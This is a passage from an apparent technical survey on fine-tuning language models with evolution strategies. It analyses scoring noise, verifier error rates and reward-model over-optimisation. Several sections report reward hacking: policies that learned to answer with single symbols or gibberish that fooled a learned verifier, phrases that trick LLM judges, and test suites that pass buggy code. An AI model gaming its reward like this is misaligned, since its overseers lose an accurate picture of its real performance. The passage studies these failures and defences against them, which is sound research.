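Cho and Han use the model's accuracy, the batch size and the correlation between two members' successes to calculate how often the members tie. Their formula matched measurements on GSM8K with an average error of 0.02. Only problems that exactly one of the two members solves can separate their scores. With 50% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8, the members disagree on about one problem in ten, so they tie about 34% of the time with 16 problems and 9% with 200. The smallest Qwen model started Countdown at 0.1%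 accuracy. At that level, two members would tie on about 70% of 200-problem batches, even if their successes were uncorrelated.

The usual remedy is partial credit. Qiu and colleagues score Countdown responses on both format and answer. In one of their examples, a response with full marks on both earns 1.1, so the format is apparently worth a tenth of a correct answer. Members that solve nothing can still differ in how often they put an answer in the requested tags, so the early updates may teach little except formatting. For mathematics, they used a plain 0-or-1 score, which was enough because the base model already solved about a quarter of the benchmark problems.

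Larger batches also help. For Sudoku, Qiu and colleagues gave each member all 800 training puzzles. At the starting accuracy of 2%, a member would solve about 16 of them, so ties are much less likely. Korotyshova and colleagues used batches of 100 and 300 prompts in two of their experiments, but their models had already learned the task through supervised training. Their optimiser, CMA-ES, uses only the ranking of the members, so it never divides by a standard deviation. It still has to order tied members, and if it does so arbitrarily, a complete tie again produces a random step.

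In a population of two, normalisation gives the members z-scores of +1 and −1 however small the gap between their scores, and Cho and Han propose dropping it. Without normalisation, ES with a population of two raised the performance of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K and the question-classification set TREC, where the normalised version collapsed or got worse. They restrict this finding to models that can already do a fair share of the task. A model that solves nothing gives ES no information with either version.

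### Evaluation noise

A score on a finite batch is an estimate of how good a member is. If a member can solve a share *p* of all problems of some kind, its score on B randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}$$

For *p* = 0.5 and B = 200, the standard error is 0.035. If each member were scored on its own 200 problems, the standard error of the difference between two members' scores would be 0.05, ten times the smallest possible step.

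Giving all members the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because a hard batch lowers every score and the z-score subtracts the common part. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' successes on the same problem. The standard error of their difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{B}}$$

With ρ = 0.8, this gives 0.022 instead of 0.05. Reaching that precision with separate prompts would take 1,000 problems per member.

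Sharing prompts also increases the update's average movement along the slope. In the linear model of Hoy and colleagues, this movement is α√s, where *s* is the slope's share of the variation in scores. If the members' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.02, all of it due to the slope, then *s* is 0.24 with separate prompts and the average movement is 0.49α, while shared prompts raise *s* to 0.62 and the movement to 0.78α.

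Prompts can be shared within an iteration and still change between iterations. The Countdown runs share the same 200 problems within and across iterations. These problems are the whole training set, so the scores measure training accuracy exactly, and any error comes from how well the problems represent Countdown in general. That error is the same in every iteration, so running more iterations doesn't average it out. Fresh batches make the scores fluctuate more between iterations, but the fluctuations partly cancel over the run.

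Greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling tokens. Giving every member the same prompts would not reduce that noise. If members sampled their tokens and had a 50% chance of solving each problem, sampling alone would give every score a standard error of 0.035.

Greedy decoding hides how close the choice between tokens was. Suppose a solution contains 50 steps where a wrong token would ruin the answer, and the model gives the right token 98% of the time at each. The greedy answer is always correct, but a sampled answer gets through all 50 steps only about 36% of the time. Averaging scores over noisy copies of the model partly offsets this, because a right token with a narrow lead loses it in some copies. Greedy scoring can also understate a model's ability. A problem that the model solves in 45% of its samples counts as a failure if the greedy answer happens to be wrong. Anyone who plans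 to sample from an ES-trained model should therefore test it with sampling.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

So far the verifier has always been right. Let *f* be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it passes, and *g* its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. A member with true accuracy *p* then has an expected score of

$$p(1-g) + (1-p)f = f + p(1-f-g)$$

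Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relation for single outputs in policy-gradient training.

With *f* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.20, a model with true accuracy *p* has an expected score of 0.05 + 0.75*p*, which ranges from 0.05 for a model that is always wrong to 0.80 for one that is always right. Four members with true accuracies of 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 score 0.425, 0.500, 0.350 and 0.425 on average. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.75, so the z-scores are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

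Real scores scatter around these averages, so random errors still weaken the signal. In the example with shared prompts, independent random errors at these rates would cut the average movement from 0.78α to about 0.50α, almost the same as with separate prompts. This is a pessimistic case because a rule-based verifier makes the same mistake on two members that write the same answer to a problem, and the mistake cancels.

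Errors that depend only on the problem also largely cancel. For example, a wrong reference answer fails every member that solves the problem correctly. Such errors still change which problems influence the update, because ES gets more signal from problems whose answers are easy to verify.

Errors do not cancel when they depend on something the policy can change. Suppose the verifier rejects 10% of right answers in one format and 50% of right answers in other formats. If three quarters of the right answers use the first format, the verifier rejects 20% of right answers overall (*g* = 0.20, as before). Noise in the weights can change the share of answers in that format, or make a population member write phrases that get wrong answers accepted.

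| Member | True accuracy | *f* | *g* | Expected score | z-score from the verifier | z-score from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three quarters in preferred format | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.425 | −0.48 | +0.23 |
| B: always in preferred format | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.475 | +1.54 | +0.23 |
| C: half in preferred format | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.408 | −1.18 | +1.15 |
| D: like A, but uses a phrase that fools the verifier | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.440 | +0.13 | −1.61 |

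The most accurate member, C, gets the lowest score, and the least accurate, D, gets the second highest. Moving towards B is fairly harmless, since it teaches the model a format, but moving towards D makes the model worse while raising its score. Using more prompts or members would only make the update follow these wrong scores more precisely.

### How often verifiers are wrong

For mathematics, rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular verifiers against labels from GPT-4o, which they had checked against human judgements. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted 86% of the correct answers. That makes *g* about 0.14 and, if half the answers are correct, *f* below 0.01. On one harder dataset *g* rose to 0.22, and on general science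 questions one verifier rejected more than half of the correct answers. The verifiers rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, so *g* can grow as training improves the model.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure in *TinyV*, where 38.5% of the answers rejected by a common verifier were correct. This is a share of the rejections, not *g*. It would correspond to a *g* of about 0.16 if 80% of all the answers were right, and about 0.42 if 60% were. The main cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answers, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

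Model-based verifiers recognise more of these answers, but irrelevant text can fool them. Cai and colleagues cite findings that language-model judges passed 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on a range of verifiers. Their own fine-tuned 1.5-billion-weight verifier accepted 29.5% of answers that were only an empty symbol, such as a single bracket. xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted 0.2% of them.

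In code, the problem is test suites that pass wrong programs. Adding a language model to detect cheating only partly solves this. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), the best model tested reached a detection score of 63% on synthetic examples.

### What training did with the errors

False negatives waste training data. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues relabelled the outputs of a GRPO run and found that the verifier had wrongly rejected about 20% of them. Early in training, half the prompts appeared to have no correct answer in their group, but after relabelling the share was 35%. GRPO learned nothing from the other 15% of prompts because the verifier had rejected all their correct answers. Adding a small language model that rechecks rejected answers sped up training and raised pass rates by up to 10%.

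*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier became very important when the training answers were hard to check. The choice of verifier appears to have mattered much less on a dataset with mostly numerical answers.

A verifier that accepts wrong answers can ruin a training run. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with several different verifiers. With a rule-based verifier, the model averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks. Having an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-weight model recheck the rejected answers raised this to 57.3%. Their fine-tuned version of that model was more accurate on labelled examples, but training with it gave an average of only 55.6%. After about 450 iterations, its scores rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same outputs fell, because the policy had learned to answer with single symbols or gibberish. When xVerify-3B was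 the verifier, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The off-the-shelf model accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols in the static test, but the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO with random errors and finds that wrong answers die out if J = 1 − *f* − *g* is positive and take over if it is negative. For *f* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.20, J is 0.75. By the algebra above, a negative J reverses the sign of every expected z-score, so the direction of the result carries over to ES. However, the algebra covers only the average update and doesn't prove that wrong answers would die out under ES.

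The rule fails for systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained on a simple task with hand-written error patterns. Some patterns delayed learning, some halted it early and some made it collapse, and neither J nor the overall error rate predicted which would happen. In an example from Cai and colleagues, *f* was 0.2 everywhere and *g* was 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others, so J was positive for both groups. GRPO on these scores lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%.

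Two corrections based on average error rates raised the result to 31.2% and 31.9%. One replaces each score *r* with (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *g*), which only shifts and rescales it. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so they pass the corrected values directly to the update. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the normalisation. In ES, z-scoring members' scores after this correction would also cancel it.

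With code tests, an average can mislead even when training goes well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained with test suites that passed some wrong programs. J was positive and, as the theory predicts, training did not make false passes more common overall. But close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, and these buggy programs were concentrated in particular tasks.

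None of these training studies used ES. Its update rule implies that random errors cancel and that errors like those of members B to D do not. How quickly ES would find such errors has to be tested, since it can only respond to a loophole that appears in some member's greedy answers. Repeating Cai and colleagues' format experiment would be an easy first test. Their verifier flips verdicts based on a hash of the problem and the answer, so it makes the same mistakes every time and would work unchanged with greedy decoding.

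## Over-optimising a learned reward model

The errors of a learned reward model depend on features such as length and tone, which a policy can change. When a policy is trained against such a model, the training reward often keeps climbing while other evaluations of the policy peak and then decline, as Lambert describes in his lecture slides. Over-optimisation refers to training past that peak.

### Four ways a rising score can mislead

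Over-optimisation begins when the policy's average true score stops rising while its average proxy score continues to rise, with both measured on prompts outside the training set. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the true score to fall.

| | Proxy score, training prompts | Proxy score, new prompts | True score, new prompts |
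|---|---|---|---|
| Useful training | rises | rises | rises |
| Overfitting to the training prompts | rises | flat or falls | flat or falls |
| Over-optimisation | rises | rises | flat or falls |

Adding training prompts fixes overfitting but not over-optimisation, because the reward model makes the same mistakes on new prompts. Noise can look like either problem. If the true scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, their mean over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.07, so a single drop of 0.05 between two checks is weak evidence of either problem.

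Reward hacking is a blatant form of over-optimisation. One example is the policy that learned to answer mathematics problems with single symbols. Over-optimisation can also be gradual. Answers may become a little longer and more confident with each update, without any single answer being absurd.

A gap between P and T isn't enough to show over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy score P equals the true score T plus independent noise, where T and the noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so only 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of any gain in the proxy score is real. But the true score still rises with the proxy score, however hard one selects, so this kind of noise can't explain a falling true score.

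### A gold model in place of people

Tracking T during training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the resulting policies' answers with the gold model.

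They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty, and the other was picking the best of *n* sampled answers by proxy score (best-of-*n*). Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, measured in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). The gold score, set to 0 for the initial policy, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

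In this section, α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the step size and the KL coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* form using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to *n* = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning form because it fitted and extrapolated best, although it can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

To find the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

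$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With the illustrative values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = e² ≈ 7.4, which is a KL divergence of 55 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 144 | 12.0 | 1.24 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

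The gold score changes slowly near its peak. Stopping at 16 nats keeps 87% of the best possible gain, and stopping at 144 keeps 84%. For any α and β, the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Neither the peak nor the decline is visible in the proxy score, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d* in these experiments.

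Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep favouring length after it stops helping. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak's height to 3.0 and moves the peak out to 403 nats.

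Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement, but using four times as many comparisons did help. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

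Scores on single questions are much less orderly than the averages, so a trainer can see the peak only by averaging over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

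Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty earned higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters, for which they mostly used PPO's defaults.

### What later work changed

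The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score and found that the curve's fitting error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Win rates still peaked and then fell. Training can exploit features other than answer length, since correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

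The effect of the amount of preference data was the least tidy part of the original results. Aouad and colleagues propose a law for it. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation *s*, and the policy knows about these scores only through M pairwise comparisons. If K is the KL divergence and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true score can't exceed

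$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A policy that stays close to the base model has little room to improve, but moving further than the comparisons justify brings no additional gain. The KL budget should therefore grow roughly with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. The formula gives an upper bound and does not predict the fall after the peak.

The group tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M and log M fitted the peak gold score almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of its variation. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies.

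Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* and exponential tilting, which reweights a pool of answers by their proxy scores, rather than training policies. Both methods choose among answers the base model has already written. With at most 8,192 answers per prompt, best-of-*n* reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats from the base model. Training can move a policy towards text the base model would almost never produce.

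### The horizontal axis for evolution strategies

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the ceiling applies to any policy with a given KL divergence, including one trained with ES. However, KL divergence isn't necessarily a good measure of how hard ES has optimised. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare optimisers, because PPO reached and passed the peak at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-*n* did. They point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either score, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour a lot.

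ES makes many changes that add KL divergence without necessarily changing the score. In the linear model of Hoy and colleagues, nearly all of the movement in weight space is random, and any part of it that alters token probabilities adds KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. The squared distance from random steps grows in proportion to the number of iterations, while that from consistent steps grows with the square of the number of iterations, so the random share should matter most early in a run. An ES curve plotted against KL divergence could therefore lie to the right of a GRPO curve even if the two methods exploited the reward model equally.

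Greedy decoding weakens the connection further. Suppose the base model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding still picks the same token, so the text that ES scores is unchanged. However, the KL divergence at this position is 0.23 nats, and the same change at 200 positions gives 45 nats, which is most of the way to the peak of the illustrative curve above.

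The proxy score on new prompts is a better axis than KL divergence because ES and GRPO both raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, PPO and best-of-*n* looked much more alike than they did against KL divergence, although PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-*n* and its gold score then peaked higher. A comparison of ES and GRPO should likewise measure how much true improvement each method delivers for a given proxy gain. KL divergence, estimated from answers sampled from the unperturbed model, is still worth recording because it shows how far the policy has moved.

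### ESSA against two reward models

Korotyshova and colleagues ran two ESSA experiments with learned reward models. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset on the helpfulness of answers, using the reward model ArmoRM. After supervised training on 19,000 examples, ESSA and LoRA-GRPO each had four hours on 1,300 further prompts. LoRA-GRPO earned the higher reward at all three adapter ranks:

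| Adapter rank | Start | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.815 | 2.909 | 3.130 |
| 16 | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| 32 | 1.815 | 2.874 | 3.089 |

Korotyshova and colleagues also compared the trained models with the starting model at rank 16.

| Model | Average length of responses | Distinct-2 | Entropy | Parameter drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 626 | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0 |
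| After ESSA | 745 | 0.613 | 0.735 | 2.403 |
| After LoRA-GRPO | 722 | 0.733 | 1.973 | 4.233 |

Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If the figures are in nats per token, the entropy of ESSA's model is about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens, and the entropy of LoRA-GRPO's model is about that of a choice among seven. Parameter drift is the size of the change in the adapter's contribution to the weights, relative to the initial size of that contribution.

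Responses grew by 19% with ESSA and 15% with LoRA-GRPO, which Korotyshova and colleagues do not consider a sign of disproportionate lengthening. The difference is larger per point of reward gained, at 108 units of length for ESSA and 68 for LoRA-GRPO. If the reward model favours long answers, ESSA's gain may owe more to that bias than LoRA-GRPO's, although the added length could also reflect more helpful detail.

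ESSA's model stayed much closer to its starting entropy and weights than LoRA-GRPO's did. It gained only 78% as much reward, so part of the difference may come from optimising less. Part may also come from the search space, since ESSA can adjust only a few thousand singular values while LoRA-GRPO can change the whole adapter. Separating the effect of ES from these two would require running GRPO on the same singular values and comparing checkpoints with equal reward. The experiment had no independent judge, so it can't show whether either method had passed its peak.

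In the second experiment, Korotyshova and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a DeBERTa reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. ESSA overtook LoRA-GRPO on validation reward within the first hour and levelled off higher. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to held-out prompts. It preferred each model's answer in 12% of cases and called the other 76% ties.

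GPT-4o thus showed no overall preference for ESSA's answers, despite their higher reward. Overfitting to the training prompts is an unlikely reason, because the reward advantage held on validation prompts. The extra reward may have come from errors in the reward model, or the answers may have improved by too little for GPT-4o to notice. The trainers could have checked which is more plausible by using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward gap into a predicted preference. A gap of 0.5, for example, predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time. If the actual gap predicts a clear win but GPT-4o's judgements are evenly split, the extra reward probably came from errors in the reward model.

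The precision of the split depends on the number of prompts, which Korotyshova and colleagues do not state. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two win rates would be about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3. A small test could therefore have missed an appreciable advantage for either model.

The result also does not show over-optimisation in the strict sense, because GPT-4o compared the two finished models with each other and not with the model they started from. Both could have improved or declined by the same amount. The even split does show that a higher reward under ES is not in itself evidence of better answers, and it does not support the idea that reward gains lead to better answers more reliably under ES than under GRPO.

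### Putting a KL penalty into the score

An ES trainer can subtract a penalty for diverging from the base model from each member's score before computing z-scores. If members answer greedily, the trainer has to compare the member's and the base model's full distributions at each position of the answer. A simpler penalty, the answer's log-probability under the member minus its log-probability under the base model, works for answers sampled from the policy but not for greedy ones. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a member gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The true KL divergence is 0.31 nats, but the log-ratio for the greedy token is −0.41. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the member's score for becoming less certain.

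This requires running the base model over every answer from every member. On 128 GPUs, two such passes over 4,096 answers took 46 seconds of each LoRA-GRPO step. If the two passes took equal time, one pass over ESSA's 32,768 answers would take about 185 seconds. ESSA's step would then lengthen from 236 to 421 seconds, making it longer than LoRA-GRPO's 361-second step.

Normalisation also makes the penalty's strength vary. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, a KL spread of 1 nat between members contributes a spread of 0.04 to the total. The penalty is a minor correction if rewards spread by 0.2, but it dominates the ranking if they spread by 0.02. GRPO avoids this because it normalises only the rewards.

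Changing the reward itself is an alternative. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tuning a KL penalty is expensive because its final effect is impossible to predict before training. They give the policy a target, which is the reward *r* that a human-written answer to the same prompt receives:

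$$R(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{human}})\big)^2$$

If the human answer earns 2.0, an output that earns 1.5 scores −0.25, one that earns 2.0 scores 0, and one that earns 3.0 scores −1. An output can therefore score worse by exceeding the human reward than by falling slightly short of it. In a test where PPO trained Llama-2-7B to write positive film reviews, optimising without a penalty brought the reward close to its maximum, but a judge model rated the naturalness of the text near zero. Using the target performed comparably to a carefully tuned KL penalty.

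ES could use this score unchanged. The trainer should square the difference for each answer before averaging, because averaging the rewards first would let an inflated reward on one prompt make up for a poor answer to another. The method needs human answers for the training prompts, and it does not reward the policy for surpassing them. A policy could also reach the target by exploiting the reward model just enough.

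### Several scorers instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. For example, three models might give one answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another 3.1, 2.9 and 0.6. The second answer has a higher mean (2.2 against 2.0) but a lower minimum (0.6 against 1.9). Using the minimum favours the first answer, which is safer if the third model's low score reflects a real flaw that the other two scores don't. In ES, the trainer should take the minimum for each answer before averaging over the batch, because averaging first can hide disagreement on individual answers.

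Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of reward-model ensembles, one by Coste and colleagues and one by Eisenstein and colleagues. The second study's title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, and no rule for combining their scores can remove an error that all the models make.

Scoring with an ensemble adds a moderate amount of time when the reward models are small. With the throughput assumed earlier, five models of 8 billion weights take 0.2 GPU-seconds per answer. An ESSA step then takes 287 seconds instead of 236, while a LoRA-GRPO step with the same ensemble takes 367.

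Another approach keeps the objectives separate. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of 32 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B over 50 generations. A reward model scores helpfulness, a safety classifier scores harmlessness, and accuracy on 100 fixed questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark measures honesty. The selection algorithm, NSGA-II, favours an adapter if no other adapter is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. An archive stores the best adapter found in each region of the space of scores. The method produces a collection of adapters, whereas ES fine-tuning produces a single model.

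Guo and colleagues report a median of 82.5% on a measure of how many kinds of preference the result serves, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, a gradient method that trains on preference pairs. On the preference benchmark RewardBench, the medians were 75.5% and 75.0% respectively. These results concern diversity more than over-optimisation. Selection by dominance can even preserve an exploit, because an adapter that gets the highest helpfulness score in the population by exploiting a flaw in the reward model stays undominated, however badly it does on the other two scores. Someone still has to choose an adapter from the archive, using some evaluation other than the three scores.

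An ES trainer who wants each objective to limit the others could instead put the three scores on a common scale and use only the lowest. A population member then gains nothing from raising one score while another remains the lowest.

### Checking and stopping

Early stopping needs a second scorer that isn't used in the updates. Every few iterations, the trainer uses it to score the unperturbed model on held-out prompts, and at the end keeps the checkpoint with the best score. ES needs this separate evaluation because the population's scores don't show how good the unperturbed model is. Dailey and colleagues found that late in training, almost every noisy copy scored worse than the unperturbed model.

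The check adds little work, because judging 200 answers every ten iterations averages 20 judgements per iteration, compared with 6,000 scored answers per iteration at the Countdown settings. Even a slow judge, or a few people, might manage that. ES also makes it easy to return to any earlier checkpoint, because a log of seeds and scores is enough to rebuild it.

If the trainer picks the best of many noisy checks, the winner's score will be partly luck, so the final result should be measured on fresh prompts, preferably with a judge not used before. The trainer doesn't have to find the exact peak, because the curve is broad at the top.

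Once the judge's scores decline, the trainer can collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the distance *d* into *k* stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. In the worked example, using two stages would raise the score at *d* = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 2.50. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Each ES run would still use a frozen reward model, and the trainer would retrain it between runs.

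### Learning from preferences without a reward model

ES can also do without a reward model, because it needs only a comparison between copies of the policy. Take a mirrored pair of members, with noise +ε and −ε, let both answer the same prompts, and ask a person or a judge model which answer is better each time. If *q* is the share of prompts on which the +ε member wins, the update from *m* such pairs is

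$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(2q_i - 1)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where α is again the step size. A member that wins every comparison contributes its full noise vector, and an even split contributes nothing. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a small difference Δ between two answers' underlying scores gives the better one a win probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4, so 2*q* − 1 is about Δ/2. The update therefore follows the same direction as ES on the underlying scores, without anyone having to estimate them. Large differences count for less than in proportion. An answer that a judge finds hugely impressive still wins only one comparison, which limits how much a single exploit can contribute.

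The main constraint is the number of comparisons needed. With 15 pairs and 200 prompts, each iteration takes 3,000 judgements, so the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used to train each of their main proxy models would cover 30 iterations. A run of 500 iterations would need 1.5 million. Collecting that many human labels is hardly practical, and a judge model would again be a fixed scorer with its own errors.

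People's judgements are a proxy too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiments can't capture this kind of error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. However, they learn from a fixed dataset, whereas the scheme above would collect judgements of the policy's latest answers.

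### An experiment that would draw the curve

Neither ESSA experiment tracked a true score during training, so neither gives a curve of gold score against proxy score for ES. Gao and colleagues' set-up could produce one with few changes. A 70-billion-parameter reward model would serve as the gold model and label comparisons for training several proxies, each on a different number of pairs, say 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000. Full-parameter ES and GRPO would then train the same base model against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and continue well past the point where the gold score stops rising.

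At regular intervals, both models would answer the same held-out prompts, once greedily and once by sampling, because greedy scores alone could favour ES and sampled scores alone could favour GRPO. The trainers would record the proxy score, gold score, KL divergence and length of the answers. As with Countdown, a fair comparison would need several seeds and a proper learning-rate search for GRPO. Repeating the ES runs with different noise scales would test whether averaging over noisy copies of the model affects how much ES over-optimises the proxy.

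ES and GRPO are best compared by their gold scores at equal proxy scores. If ES's gold score is consistently higher, ES gets more real improvement from the same flawed reward model. If the curves of gold score against proxy score coincide but ES stops at a lower proxy score, ES is only optimising less, and stopping GRPO early would achieve the same result.

Scoring takes a manageable amount of compute. At the throughput assumed earlier, an 8-billion-weight proxy would take about 33 GPU-hours to score the 3 million answers from an ES run. Running fifty checks with the gold model, each on two answers to each of 500 prompts, would add about 5 GPU-hours in total. Generating the answers would take more compute than either.

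## Is a flawed score harder to exploit with evolution strategies?

Qiu and colleagues call ES "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than reinforcement learning. Their argument has three premises:

1. ES maximises the average score of a neighbourhood of weights, because it scores noisy copies of the model and climbs the smoothed objective. Reinforcement learning, as they describe it, optimises a single solution.
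2. A hacked solution usually has a poor neighbourhood, so most small changes to its weights lose the high score.
3. Sampling each token separately makes a policy-gradient run more likely to hit on a single hacking action, such as a nonsensical symbol that happens to score well.

If these premises hold, ES should exploit the same flawed score less often than GRPO. The argument depends mostly on the premise about poor neighbourhoods, which Qiu and colleagues assert but do not measure. Their evidence on language models comes from one experiment.

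### Training a model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. Each prompt came with a reference, meant to be the shortest correct answer, and the score compared only lengths in characters:

$$R(y) = -\,\big|\,\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)\,\big|$$

Here *y* is the model's response and *s* is the reference. One training prompt was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference "No". (The premises imply "Yes", but only the length of the reference affects the score.) The test set had eight other prompts, including ones that asked for the capital of France and 15% of 200, and each trained model gave 20 sampled responses per prompt.

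Both methods generated 30 responses per training prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, with four random seeds per setting. Qiu and colleagues tried three noise scales for ES and eleven values of the KL coefficient β for GRPO, including zero. They rescaled the results so that 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters. The table shows the settings that averaged above 0.85, with standard deviations over runs and length differences calculated from the rescaled results.

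| Method | Score | Average length difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 (hacked runs excluded) | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 characters | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 (hacked runs excluded) | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
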